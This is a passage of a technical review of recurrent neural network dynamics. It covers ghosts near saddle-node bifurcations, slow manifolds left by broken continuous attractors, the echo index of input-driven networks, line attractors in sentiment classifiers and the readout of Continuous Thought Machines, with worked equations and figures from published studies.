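Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to find out when such solutions appear. Most had to distinguish two cues. A cue lasted 30 milliseconds, a variable delay followed, and the network then had 50 milliseconds to respond on the matching output channel. In one version of the task, it also had to return its outputs to zero afterwards.

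Smaller networks trained on the delayed-activation task showed two solutions. In some, the state moved slowly along a line of slow points, and in others it moved around a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach. Both produced the same kind of sequence during the trial, with neurons becoming active one after another. They differed only afterwards, when the slow-point networks settled into steady activity and the cycling networks repeated the whole sequence, including the response. A limit cycle is an attractor, but the output depends on how far around the loop the state has moved, so knowing only that the state is on the cycle is not enough to predict the output.

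Long delays, high learning rates and the requirement to return to zero all favoured cycles. In the large experiment, that requirement almost eliminated the other solution. As in the working-memory networks of Stroud and colleagues, a detail of the scoring determined what kind of dynamics developed. The solution could also change during training. One network first formed a line of slow points, which gradually curved into a cycle.

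To explain the effect of the delay, Kurtkaya and colleagues compared the ghost equation with an equally simple cycle, x = sin(2πrt), whose output is 1 while x is negative. The cycle waits for half a period, so a delay of T requires r = 1/(2T). When the delay and response times are equal, the largest safe learning rate is about 9.1/T⁴ for the ghost and 0.042/T² for the cycle, with T in units of the neurons' time constant. These limits are equal at T ≈ 15, so the ghost can be trained with larger steps at shorter delays and the cycle at longer ones. If the delay is much longer than the response, the limits scale as T⁻⁵ for the ghost and T⁻³ for the cycle.

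In the trained networks, the fitted exponent was −2.40 without the return to zero, which is within the range predicted for cycles, and −1.57 with it, which is shallower than either model predicts. In another 8,000 networks that could respond without a delay, learning depended only mildly on the length of the response, which suggests that the delay is what makes the task hard to learn.

In these experiments, Kurtkaya and colleagues labelled a successful network a "ghost point" solution if its activity varied little after the trial. A network that had settled at an ordinary attractor would also meet that criterion, so the counts show when networks stop cycling but not how many store a memory without an attractor.

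### What survives when a line of resting states breaks

Ghosts hold a state for a limited time, but many tasks require a network to remember a quantity, such as an angle, that can take any value in a range. The classical solution is a line or ring attractor, also called a continuous attractor. It has a well-known weakness, which a two-unit example from Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, shows clearly:

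dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂]₊,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁]₊.

The brackets replace negative values with zero. If w is exactly 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative coordinate is at rest, and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ can store any value from −1 to 1. For other values of w close to 1, the difference follows dd/dt = (w − 1)d until the state nears an end of the line. At w = 0.99 the only attractor is at d = 0, so every stored value eventually decays to 0. At w = 1.01 there are attractors at the two ends, and the network eventually retains only the sign of d.

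A one per cent change in the weights has produced two quite different basin maps, neither of which resembles the original. Yet after 10 time units, d has changed by only about 10 per cent in either case. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this holds generally. If the continuous attractor is bounded and pulls in nearby states fast enough, a small change to the dynamics leaves a slow manifold of the same shape, close to the original. Nearby states are still attracted to this manifold and then drift along it.

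They call this manifold a ghost too, but unlike the ghost of a saddle-node, it may contain attractors of its own, and trajectories do not leave it except possibly at its edges. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction, the ring of resting states broke up into 2 to 12 fixed points, but the ring survived as a path connecting them.

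The average error of a memory after time t is at most t times the greatest speed on the manifold. In the example with w = 0.99, d changes at a rate of at most 0.01, so the bound on the error in d is 0.1 at t = 10 and 1 at t = 100. If all starting values of d are equally likely, the actual average errors are 0.048 and 0.32. The bound is useful for short tasks but uninformative once it exceeds the size of the manifold.

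To see whether training produces such solutions, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of several designs, with 64, 128 or 256 units, either to remember the direction of a target or to track a heading while turning. All the solutions had a slow manifold that matched the ring of possible angles. Most had a few stable fixed points on the ring, with saddles between them. At 256 steps, the duration used in training, the error stayed within the bound. Networks that were equally accurate at 256 steps could differ greatly in accuracy when run indefinitely, because the long-run error depends on the number of stable points.

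A single equation for an angle θ reproduces this:

dθ/dt = −0.0005 sin(nθ).

The equation has n attractors, evenly spaced around the circle. For any n, no angle drifts by more than 7.3 degrees in 256 steps. In the long run, the average error is 22.5 degrees for n = 4 and 7.5 degrees for n = 12. The basin map describes the long run correctly, but for n = 4 it wrongly implies that the network can report only four directions at the deadline.

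### A cell that remembers and stays responsive

Unlike Ságodi and colleagues, who want to keep the attractor as an idealisation, Koch and colleagues want to replace it. They argue that a living system must keep a memory when a signal is interrupted and revise it when the signal changes, and that stable attractors provide only the first. Their main example is the single epithelial cell, which migrates towards epidermal growth factor, a signalling protein that activates receptors on the cell surface.

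At high receptor concentrations, the receptor network is bistable, with one attractor at low activity and another at high activity. A pulse of growth factor moves it to the high state, where it stays after the pulse ends, so further pulses change nothing. In simulations, the cell keeps migrating in the direction of the first signal unless a later one is about seven times as strong. Nandan, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Cells use molecular working memory to navigate in changing chemoattractant fields*, found that such a cell cannot resolve the conflict between the first signal and a later one from the opposite side.

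At a slightly lower concentration, just outside the bistable range, the high state is an attractor only while growth factor is present. When the growth factor is removed, a ghost keeps the activity high for about 40 minutes on average, although the underlying reactions take less than a minute. A new pulse during this time prolongs the memory, while a later one starts a new response. Koch and colleagues report, from both theory and experiments, that epithelial cells work this way.

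The double well with two added terms gives a rough version of both cells:

dx/dt = x − x³ − k + u.

Here u is 1 during a signal and 0 otherwise, and a positive x means the cell remembers a signal. Suppose a signal lasts 10 time units. If k is 0.3, x settles at 0.79 afterwards and stays there. If k is 0.39, the upper attractor does not exist without a signal, but x remains positive for about 32 units after the signal ends. A second signal restarts this period. The basin map without a signal has only the low attractor, so for those 32 units it wrongly implies that the cell has forgotten the signal.

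The example does not show that attractors make a system unresponsive in general. Sussillo and Barak's three-line network stores its memories in attractors and still updates them easily, because its pulses come in both signs. The bistable cell stays on because growth factor can switch the receptors on but not off. A ghost lets the cell forget the growth factor without needing a second signal.

But the ghost needs precise tuning. The memory shortens from 32 units to 18 if k rises from 0.39 to 0.40, and becomes permanent if k falls to 0.38. Stanoev, Nandan and Koseska (2020), in *Organization at criticality enables processing of time‐varying signals by receptor networks*, recognised this problem and proposed that cells keep their receptor concentration near the critical value by recycling receptors.

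Koch and colleagues also reject chains of saddles, the mechanism that Rabinovich proposed for odours, because moderate noise drove the state off such a chain in their models. Chains of ghosts guided the state reliably even under strong noise. They less convincingly interpret the plane of slow points in Sussillo and Barak's pulse-averaging network as a multi-dimensional ghost. The plane contains two fixed points, so it is closer to the slow manifolds that Ságodi and colleagues describe.

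### Longer delays

One could reply that a region that holds the state for the whole task is effectively an attractor. Ságodi and colleagues make this precise by showing that if the greatest speed on a slow manifold is η, a change to the dynamics no larger than η can turn the manifold into a true continuous attractor. A network that drifts slowly enough is therefore close to one with a continuous attractor, and behaves almost identically over a short task.

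Networks trained on the same memory task can behave differently when the delay is extended. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. They then let each network run on without input past the end of the delay. In 703 networks, the activity stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory. In 534, it drifted along a slow manifold to a fixed point that did not store the memory. The remaining 287 either ended on limit cycles or ended on a limit cycle for some stimuli and a fixed point for others.

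Networks that stored the memory at a fixed point were unaffected by a delay five times as long as in training. Those with slow manifolds retained the memory for delays up to twice the trained length, then gradually lost it. For the slow-manifold networks, a basin map predicts the wrong output at the trained delay, but becomes correct if the delay is long enough.

A ghost can produce more than one delay, because the time until escape also depends on where the state enters. With m = 0.0001, a state takes 236 units to escape if it enters at −0.01, 157 if it enters at 0, and 79 if it enters at 0.01. Something like this may explain a result in *Critical organisation for complex temporal tasks in neural networks* (Ramesan, Nandan and colleagues, 2024). Networks of only three units were trained to reproduce the interval between two events. They did so by passing through slow points near a saddle-node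 bifurcation, and they generalised over a range of intervals.

### Added disturbances

When Ghazizadeh and Ching added noise to the first stimulus, modest noise ruined the memory in the fixed-point networks, even though one would expect true attractors to resist noise better. The slow-manifold networks could tolerate noise with more than ten times the variance of the stimulus. A basin map explains the fixed-point networks' failures, because the noise accumulated while the stimulus was on and carried the state into the wrong basin, which then preserved the error.

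Noise that arrives during the delay can shorten the passage through a ghost. If random fluctuations of strength σ = 0.01 act on dx/dt = m + x² throughout, the average passage time for m = 0.01 is still 31 units, but for m = 0.0001 it falls from 314 to 128. Moving m closer to zero barely lengthens the passage, because even at m = 0 the average is only 135.

At m = −0.0001 the system has an attractor, but noise pushes the state out of it, and the average passage time is 143 units. With this much noise, the attractor holds the state only about a tenth longer than the ghost does. At m = −0.01 the attractor is much further from the edge of its basin, and the average passage time is around 10¹³ units. How long a noisy memory lasts therefore depends on how deep the basin is relative to the noise, which a map of only the attractors does not show.

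A single push can also distinguish the cases. In the ghost with m = 0.0001, a push of 0.05 to the right at x = 0 cuts the remaining time from 157 units to 20. The same push would also move the state out of the shallow attractor at m = −0.0001, whose basin ends only 0.02 away, but the state would return to the attractor at m = −0.01. To find out which kind of memory a circuit has, an experimenter could therefore apply brief pushes of increasing size during the delay and see whether the activity comes back.

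## Networks whose input keeps changing: switches and sentences

Unlike a sudden push, which only moves a network's state, an input that lasts changes the rule that updates the state. While it is on, it therefore also changes the attractors and their basins. Most trained networks receive lasting input, because a sentence or a sensor signal keeps arriving until the answer is due. A fixed point can also move because of the network's own memory, as in Hannagan's image classifier, but in the networks below the outside input moves it.

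### A pulse that removes an attractor

The double well with an input u is

dx/dt = x − x³ + u.

Suppose the state rests at x = 1 when a pulse of u = −0.5 begins. For positive x, the largest value of x − x³ is 0.385, at x = 0.577. A constant input below −0.385 therefore makes the velocity negative at every positive x, and the right-hand attractor disappears. With u = −0.5 the only attractor is at −1.19, and its basin is the whole line.

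When the pulse ends, the original basins return, so the outcome depends on whether x has crossed zero by then. The time x takes to reach zero is the integral of 1/(x³ − x + 0.5) from 0 to 1. We can estimate it by dividing the distance into ten steps of 0.1 and multiplying each step by the average of 1/speed at its two ends. The speed is 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.329 at x = 0.9, so the first step takes 0.1 × (2.00 + 3.04)/2, or 0.25 units. The ten steps add up to 4.96, and finer steps give 4.97.

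| x | Speed to the left | Time reached (finer steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.329 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.212 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.143 | 1.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.116 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.164 | 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.227 | 4.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.308 | 4.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 4.75 |
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 4.97 |

A pulse of 4.9 units leaves the state at about 0.03, and it then returns to 1. A pulse of 5.1 units leaves it at about −0.07, and it continues to −1. The state spends a third of its travel time between 0.7 and 0.5, in the slow region, or "ghost", left by the vanished attractor.

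Neither constant-input map alone can predict the choice. Whatever the length of the pulse, the state stays on the right under the map for u = 0 and ends on the left under the map for u = −0.5. As with the late answers of the context network, one has to follow the trajectory under the pulse and then look up the state at the end of the pulse in the zero-input map. The outcome also depends on the strength of the pulse. The crossing takes 17.3 units at u = −0.4 and 1.4 at u = −1, while at u = −0.3 the state settles at 0.79 and never crosses.

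If the pulse can still stop early but nothing else can change, the commitment time is 4.97. The state does not come within 0.01 of the attractor at −1.19 until t = 7.3. A device that reads the sign of x at t = 4, while the pulse is still on, reports "right" even though the only attractor at that moment is on the left.

### The same pulse, repeated

When pulses of 3 units, each too short to change the choice on its own, arrive with gaps of 2 units between them, the state settles into a cycle. It falls to about 0.47 during each pulse and recovers to about 0.97 in each gap. A state that starts at −1 stays on the left under the same pulses. This input sequence therefore has two stable responses, and the starting state determines which one occurs.

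With gaps of 1 unit, the state does not recover fully. It begins the second through sixth pulses at 0.83, 0.78, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.52. During the sixth pulse, at about t = 22.3, it crosses zero and then stays on the left, where the only remaining stable response is.

A map drawn for the average of a fluctuating input can give the wrong prediction. Here the average is −0.375, just weak enough for the right-hand attractor to survive if the input were constant. The averaged map therefore predicts that the state will stay on the right, but it stays there for only five pulses.

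### Attractors for a rule that changes

Mathematicians describe such systems using entire solutions instead of fixed points. An entire solution is a sequence of states, one for every past and future time step, that follows the update rule under a given input. The cycle between 0.47 and 0.97 is an entire solution if the pulses have always been arriving and always will. A fixed point is the special case in which neither the input nor the state ever changes.

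The pullback attractor extends the idea of an attractor to networks with changing input. If a network could have started in any state ten steps ago, then a given input history leaves it in one of a set of possible states now. This set shrinks as the starting point moves back to a hundred steps ago, then a thousand, and the set that remains in the limit is the pullback attractor at the present moment. If the pullback attractor is a single state at every moment, the network has the echo state property, meaning that after an infinitely long past its state depends only on the input. Engineers have traditionally regarded this property as a requirement for reliable computation.

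It doesn't guarantee reliability, as Andrea Ceni, Peter Ashwin and colleagues point out in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*. They use an example from the mathematician Peter Kloeden and colleagues:

x(t+1) = tanh(u(t)·x(t)/(1 + |x(t)|)).

Let u be 2/3 before time zero and 1.5 from then on. Each step multiplies a small x by roughly u. Before time zero, every state therefore shrinks towards zero, and an infinite past leaves the state at exactly zero. The only entire solution is x = 0 throughout, so the network has the echo state property. From time zero onwards, however, nearby states move away from zero. A network started ten steps before time zero is close to but not exactly at zero when the input changes, and it then moves to about 0.41 or −0.41, depending on the sign of its starting state. Pullback attraction describes how the past leads to the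 present state, but a decision also depends on what happens afterwards.

Ceni and his co-authors therefore count only entire solutions that attract a neighbourhood of states forwards in time, at a rate that does not depend on when the network starts. The echo index is the number of these solutions for a given input sequence. Together, the solutions must attract all starting states except a set of zero volume, and they must stay at least a fixed distance apart. If no such set of solutions exists, for example because the responses are chaotic, the index is undefined. The double well has an echo index of 2 under the pulses with long gaps and 1 under those with short gaps.

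### Weak inputs and strong inputs

The same authors proved what happens at the two extremes, one of which is weak input. Suppose that, without input, each step brings nearby states closer to a fixed point by a factor M below 1, and that a weak input can move the state by at most γ per step. A state at distance d from the fixed point is then at most Md + γ away after one step. Over many steps, this bound approaches γ/(1 − M). With M = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the state ends up no more than 0.1 from the fixed point. If the contraction holds over a region larger than this bound, the state cannot leave that region, and all trajectories inside it converge on one moving response. Each suitable attractor of the input-free network therefore becomes a stable response, and a weak enough input typically doesn't change how many there are.

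A very strong input has the opposite effect. Units with a bounded activation function such as tanh saturate, so a change in the previous state hardly changes the next one. All trajectories then converge, and the echo index is 1. The proof requires that every unit receive input and that the input not point in a direction to which some unit is nearly insensitive.

A network of one unit shows both regimes:

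x(t+1) = tanh(1.01x(t) + w·u(t)),

with u drawn at random between −1 and 1. Without input it has attractors at about 0.17 and −0.17, and a constant input of about 0.0007 is enough to remove one of them. At w = 0.0006, the ten starting states in the simulation ended on two separate responses. At w = 0.01 they all joined a single response, which kept switching between the places where the two attractors had been. At w = 0.05 that response wandered around zero. The zero-input map has two basins in all three cases. At the two larger values of w it wrongly implies that the starting state determines the long-run sign of x, when the recent input does.

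### Switching between two maps

Even when the number of responses matches the number of attractors, the boundary between them can be in a different place. An example in the echo-index paper, mentioned earlier for its moving boundary, has two units with the rule

x(t+1) = ¾x(t) + ¼ tanh(Wx(t) + u(t)).

W is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 1.5. At each step, the input is either (0.25, 0.15) or its negative, chosen at random with equal probability. Held constant, either input gives two attractors, one at positive x₂ and one at negative x₂. The units do not affect each other, so x₂ alone determines which attractor the network reaches under a constant input. The boundary is at x₂ = −0.32 under the first input and at 0.32 under the second. For starting states between these boundaries, the basins for the two inputs give opposite predictions.

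Ceni and his co-authors proved that every sequence of these two inputs has one stable response above x₂ = 0.54 and another below −0.54. For the random sequence they simulated, the boundary between the two basins started at x₂ = −0.1132, so the state (0.1, −0.1) went to the upper response and (0.1, −0.2) to the lower one. The map for the average input, zero, has its boundary at x₂ = 0, so it predicts the lower response for both states.

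They also started the network from two points very near the boundary whose x₂ values differed by only 10⁻¹¹. The trajectories were nearly identical for about 230 steps before one went up and the other down. If the input sequence is known in advance, the starting point determines the outcome. If any sequence of the two inputs can follow, the network is committed once x₂ leaves the strip between −0.32 and 0.32, because both inputs then keep x₂ on the same side.

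### How often each input repeats

Between the weak and strong extremes, the count depends on the timing of the input. Ashwin and Ceni studied networks that switch between a finite set of inputs, and set a minimum and maximum number of times each input repeats before the next (*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, 2023).

If each input repeats enough times in a row, the state nearly reaches an attractor before the input changes. One can then predict the state's path by checking which basin of the next map contains the current attractor. Ashwin and Ceni proved that the echo index is at least the number of distinct paths of this kind. If one of the maps has a single attractor that draws in all states, and the repeats are long enough, the index is exactly 1. They also warn that faster switching can create stable responses near a basin boundary, and that tracing paths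 through the separate attractors would not reveal them.

Their numerical example modifies the two-unit network by replacing 1.5 with 1.75 and using the inputs (0.25, 0.05) and (−0.25, −0.5). The network has two attractors under the first input and only one, at negative x₂, under the second. The second input still leaves a slow region at positive x₂, much as the pulse does in the double well. It takes about 30 consecutive repeats of the second input to move every state in the first map's upper basin into its lower basin.

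Ashwin and Ceni ran this network from 50 starting states under many random sequences. When the longest permitted run of the second input exceeded 30 steps, all the trajectories eventually merged. Shorter runs could leave two responses. But if the first input also appeared only briefly, runs of the second input shorter than 30 steps could merge the trajectories, because the state did not recover between those runs. The short gaps in the double well have the same effect.

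The number of responses an experimenter sees also depends on when the experiment ends. After 100 steps, the number of groups formed by the 50 trajectories often still exceeded the echo index. After 1,000 steps, some input sequences that permitted long runs still appeared to have two responses, because a long enough run had not yet occurred. The echo index describes the limit of infinite time, so it can be as misleading as a basin map for a readout at step 100.

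### A context that the network must remember

The echo index is more informative when the network has to retain information while other input keeps arriving. Ceni and his co-authors trained a network of 500 units on such a task. Two input signals fluctuate continuously, and brief pulses on two further lines turn a context "on" or "off". Each of these two lines has a 1 per cent chance of a pulse at each step. One output has to give the current context as +1 or −1, and the other has to copy the first signal if the context is "on" and the second if it is "off". In the task that Mante and colleagues used, the context input stayed on throughout the trial, whereas this network has to retain the context after the pulse ends. Feeding the context output back into the units helps it do so.

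After training, the network started from 100 random states with the context pulses off and the two signals still running. Every trajectory joined one of two moving responses, one for each context. This suggests an echo index of 2, although 100 starts cannot prove it. Both responses look erratic because they follow the signals, but they are stable in the sense that trajectories joining the same response converge.

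Knowing which response the state will join is enough to predict the first output, but the second output changes from step to step, so predicting it also requires knowing the state's position along that response. Similarly, an analyst can use a fixed-point map to identify which signal the network is copying, but not to determine the signal's current value.

### Attractors joined by excitable connections

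If the input consists of brief pulses separated by silence, a zero-input map is a better guide, provided it also shows how the pulses move the state. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) drew such maps in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*. They represent a trained network as a graph whose nodes are attractors. An arrow, which they call an excitable connection, links one attractor to another if a limited disturbance can carry the state from the first into the basin of the second. The connection's threshold is the shortest distance from the first attractor to that basin. Because an input usually pushes the state in only a few directions, they also define a threshold based only on the states the input can reach.

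Their test task is Sussillo and Barak's pulse-memory task with two input lines instead of three, so the network needs four attractors. Two independent units can do this:

x_j(t+1) = tanh(3x_j(t) + 6u_j(t)).

Without input, each unit rests near 1 or −1, and the boundary between the two basins is at zero. If a unit near 1 receives a pulse of −1, its next state is tanh(3 − 6), which is close to −1. A pulse of +1 gives tanh(9), so the unit stays near 1. The pulse lasts one step and puts the state almost exactly on the new attractor, so the transient can hardly affect the output.

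Ceni and colleagues then trained networks of 500 units and extracted the graph automatically. They found the fixed points by minimising the speed, recorded where the pulses sent the state, and ran the network without input from a grid of points around each attractor. In one accurate network, the attractors lay in a plane, but the pulses drove the state out of it, so switching took place in three dimensions. A basin map of that plane alone would therefore omit the states from which the network switches.

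The graph can also explain errors. One network had a mean squared error of only about 10⁻³ but made visible mistakes around step 13,200 of the test. It had learned two extra attractors. At one of them the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1), and the mistakes occurred when the state moved there from the neighbouring correct attractor.

For each arrow, Ceni and colleagues also calculated an effective excitability: of the grid points that left the original basin, the share that went to the new attractor, divided by the connection's threshold. The value is high when the target basin is large and close. They compared two networks with nearly the same training error, about 10⁻⁴. The one whose graph had unwanted arrows and uneven excitabilities broke down when the noise in each unit reached a standard deviation of 0.08, while the other withstood noise up to 0.14. The graphs plausibly explain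 this difference, but two networks are too few to show that the graph predicts robustness in general.

The method relies on periods without input between pulses, which arrived at about one step in ten. The thresholds are measured from attractors, so they may not apply if a pulse arrives before the state has reached one. Ceni and colleagues leave longer inputs to future work.

### Counting good and bad words

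A network reading text gets no pause in its input, and each word arrives while the effects of earlier words are still fading. Even so, zero-input analysis works surprisingly well on sentiment classifiers, networks that read a review and judge whether it is positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained a plain recurrent network and three gated designs, in which extra units control what the network keeps and overwrites. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Each network reads one word at a time, and a weighted sum of its units after the last word gives the answer.

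In the main example, an LSTM (a type of gated network) trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in activity. A search for fixed points at zero input found about 500 approximate ones along a curve, which ran in the direction that the readout measures. Positive words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along the curve, negative words such as "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The position on the curve therefore stores a running count of positive and negative words.

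The points are fixed only to within a tolerance. At the threshold used, the root-mean-square change per unit is below 10⁻⁴ per word. A state drifting at that limit would move by less than 0.02 per unit over an average Yelp review of 175 words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also converted each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian into a time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, measured in words. The longest was around 1,000 words and the next two around 100. After 175 words, a decaying memory retains 84 per cent of its size if its time constant is 1,000 words, and 17 per cent if it is 100. For a review of ordinary length, it therefore does not matter whether a true line of attractors exists, as with the slow rings that Ságodi and colleagues studied.

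Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word is the projection of its immediate effect onto the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, the selection vector of Mante and colleagues. More fully, if k words remain after word x, its contribution to the final state is

Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (l_a·J_inp x).

J_inp is the input Jacobian, which converts the word into a displacement of the state, and r_a and l_a are the right and left eigenvectors. The linear approximation predicts the next state with an error of around 10 per cent, but the errors accumulate, so a network that uses it for a whole review classifies much less accurately than the original network.

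The pattern was similar for nearly all the designs and data sets. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends it to more categories and reports that the attractors for N categories form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues recognised that this explanation was incomplete. In the formula, each word's contribution is independent of the other words, so "not" cannot change the meaning of "bad". A classifier that only counts words, ignoring their order, scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, while the gated networks scored between 95.1 and 95.8 per cent. The line attractor explains how the networks count words, but not why they scored higher than the classifier.

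### What "not" does to the next word

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Niru Maheswaranathan and David Sussillo looked for the missing part. They began with an artificial language in which words have values from −2 to 2. A word like "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and a word like "not" reverses the values of the next four. They trained networks to keep a running total over random sequences of 50 words. The networks stored the total along a line, as before, but the two modifying words pushed the state off the line, for one step after "extremely" and four after "not".

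Two variables are enough to show how this works:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)(1 + c(t)),  c(t+1) = 0.79c(t) + m(t).

Here p is the position on the line, c is the displacement from the line, and v is the value of the current word. The term m is −2 for "not", +1 for "extremely" and 0 for other words. After "not", c is −2, so "bad", with a value of −1, adds +1 to the total. After "extremely", "bad" adds −2. The displacement fades with each word that follows. If one neutral word comes between "not" and "bad", "bad" adds 0.58. With two neutral words it adds 0.25, and with three it adds almost nothing.

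Without input, p stays constant and c decays, so every state (p, c) relaxes to (p, 0). The states (0, 0) and (0, −2) are therefore equivalent on the zero-input map, since both end at (0, 0). They also give the same current output, which depends on p. Yet the word "bad" moves p to −1 from the first state and to +1 from the second. A basin map would correctly predict the output if the review ended in either state, but not if another word followed.

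In a real network, the factor 1 + c corresponds to a change in the input Jacobian. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this to find modifying words in their best Yelp network, a gated network called a GRU. They started it from a point on the line, gave it each of the 10,000 most common words in turn, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed. Most words changed it very little. Those above the chosen threshold included "not", "never" and "definitely", and the less obvious "zero" and "worst".

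After a modifying word, the state took between 5 and 10 words to return to the line attractor. The displacements lay mostly in a plane, which accounted for 96.2 per cent of their variation. Negating words moved the state into one region of the plane and emphasising words into another. The average time constants in the plane's two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words. The plane does not show up in the two directions in which activity varies most, so an analyst who plots only those directions would see the line attractor and miss the mechanism for "not".

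To test whether the network needs these displacements, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the component of the state in this plane after every word. The network still added up good and bad words but no longer handled modifiers properly. In the artificial language, removing the single most relevant fast-decaying mode eliminated the effect of "extremely", and removing a pair of oscillating modes eliminated the effect of "not". These interventions are stronger evidence than the geometry alone because they show that the output depends on directions we would dismiss as rapidly forgotten if we analyzed the network with zero input.

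### The first and last words

The network's starting state is also off the line, in the direction that emphasising words push it, so opening words count for more. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the starting state that lay in the modifier plane, the network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly, a loss of 0.17 percentage points. Removing the part that lay in a random plane made no difference.

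The last words also count for more, because the output is read before their initial effect can fade. A word with a clear positive or negative meaning moves the output sharply at first, and part of this effect fades over about 50 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank inputs to each review to let the state settle. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points (20 reviews) on the test set and by 0.2 points (1,000 reviews) on the training set. Waiting for the state to approach the line thus made the answers slightly worse, although the small net loss may hide a larger number of answers that changed in both directions.

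They then added these effects to the simple word counter. In the new model, up to 400 modifying words change the weights of the words after them, and the change fades exponentially. The beginning and end of the review have adjustable effects too.

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp test reviews |
|---|---|
| Word counting alone | 93.57% |
| With effects at the beginning and end | 94.37% |
| With modifying words | 95.40% |
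| With both | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The full model closes about 90 per cent of the gap between word counting and the GRU, and modifying words account for most of the improvement. This fits the relative sizes of the two effects in the network, where the ablations at the beginning and end reduce performance only slightly.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors in the plain recurrent network too, although the version trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The plain network has no clear modifier plane, gives "awesome" nearly the same score with or without "not" in front, and reaches only 92.96 per cent accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that it is harder to train, since in principle it could use the same mechanism. Two networks can therefore store sentiment along similar lines of slow points and still score "not awesome" differently, because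 their states respond differently to the next word while away from the line.

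## An image classifier whose fixed point moves at every step

Hannagan analysed an image classifier called a Continuous Thought Machine (CTM). Unlike the sentiment networks, the CTM receives a constant input, but the rule that updates its state still changes because a record of its past feeds back into the update. The answer also comes from this record, so knowing where the state is heading may not be enough to predict the answer.

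### Fifty ticks on one image

*Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes the CTM, a recurrent network designed to make the timing of neural activity part of the computation. The version that Hannagan studied sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes. A conventional image network first converts the photograph into 196 feature vectors. These stay fixed while 4,096 recurrent neurons run for 50 steps, called ticks, always starting from the same learned state.

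At each tick, an attention mechanism compares a query vector with the 196 feature vectors and returns their weighted average, with more weight on those that match the query. A layer shared by all the neurons combines this average with the current state z and gives each neuron one new input value. Each neuron then passes its own recent input values through a small private network, whose output is the neuron's next activity. Finally, the CTM updates its record of which neurons have been active together. For neurons i and j the record is

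S_ij(t) = Σ_τ e^(−r_ij(t−τ)) z_i(τ)z_j(τ) / √(Σ_τ e^(−r_ij(t−τ))),

where τ runs over all ticks up to t and r_ij is a learned rate of forgetting. Darlow and colleagues call this quantity synchronization. A weighted sum over 8,196 randomly chosen pairs gives a score for each class, and another over 2,048 pairs gives the next query. After training on ImageNet, only 3 of the 8,196 pairs had any meaningful forgetting. For the rest, the record is simply the sum of all products so far, divided by √t.

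Such a readout can separate trajectories that end in the same state. Suppose two neurons pass through the states (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0) for one image and (1, −1), (2, −1) and (1, 0) for another. The products of the two neurons' activities add up to 3 for the first image and −3 for the second, although both trajectories end at (1, 0), where the product is zero.

The CTM scores the classes at every tick and also computes its certainty, which is 0 if all classes are equally probable and 1 if one class has all the probability. Hannagan, like Darlow and colleagues, takes the answer from the most certain tick. The median of these ticks was 39, and accuracy was about 72 per cent. Training minimises the average of the error at the most certain tick and the error at the tick where the error is lowest, with no reward for the state coming to rest.

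### Reading a history instead of a state

Darlow and colleagues first tried to read the answer from the current state, but the neurons oscillated and the model's behaviour was unstable. In a later version of the paper, they add that such a readout ties the state too closely to the answer and so limits the dynamics it can produce. On small mazes, the standard CTM found the whole route in 65.9 per cent of cases, against 37.5 per cent for a version that took both its answer and its queries from the current state. Because the queries changed as well as the answer, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout. Accumulation alone is not enough, because an LSTM with the same kind of readout as the standard CTM solved only 33.8 per cent.

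Jacobs, Budzinski and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time*. They trained recurrent networks, in which each neuron exchanged signals only with its neighbours, to label each pixel of an image with the object it belongs to. On handwritten digits, a network of coupled oscillators labelled 50 per cent of the digits' pixels correctly when the readout used only the last state, and 90 per cent when it used a learned weighting of the whole time series. A plain average over time, which discards the timing of the activity, gave only 46 per cent, so the timing mattered in that network.

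A compressed record also loses detail. In *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a CTM had to reproduce a sequence of 100 random vectors with entries between −1 and 1. Its mean squared error was 0.31, barely better than the 0.33 a network would get by always outputting zero. Adding a separate long-term memory brought the error below 0.05.

### One fixed point at a time

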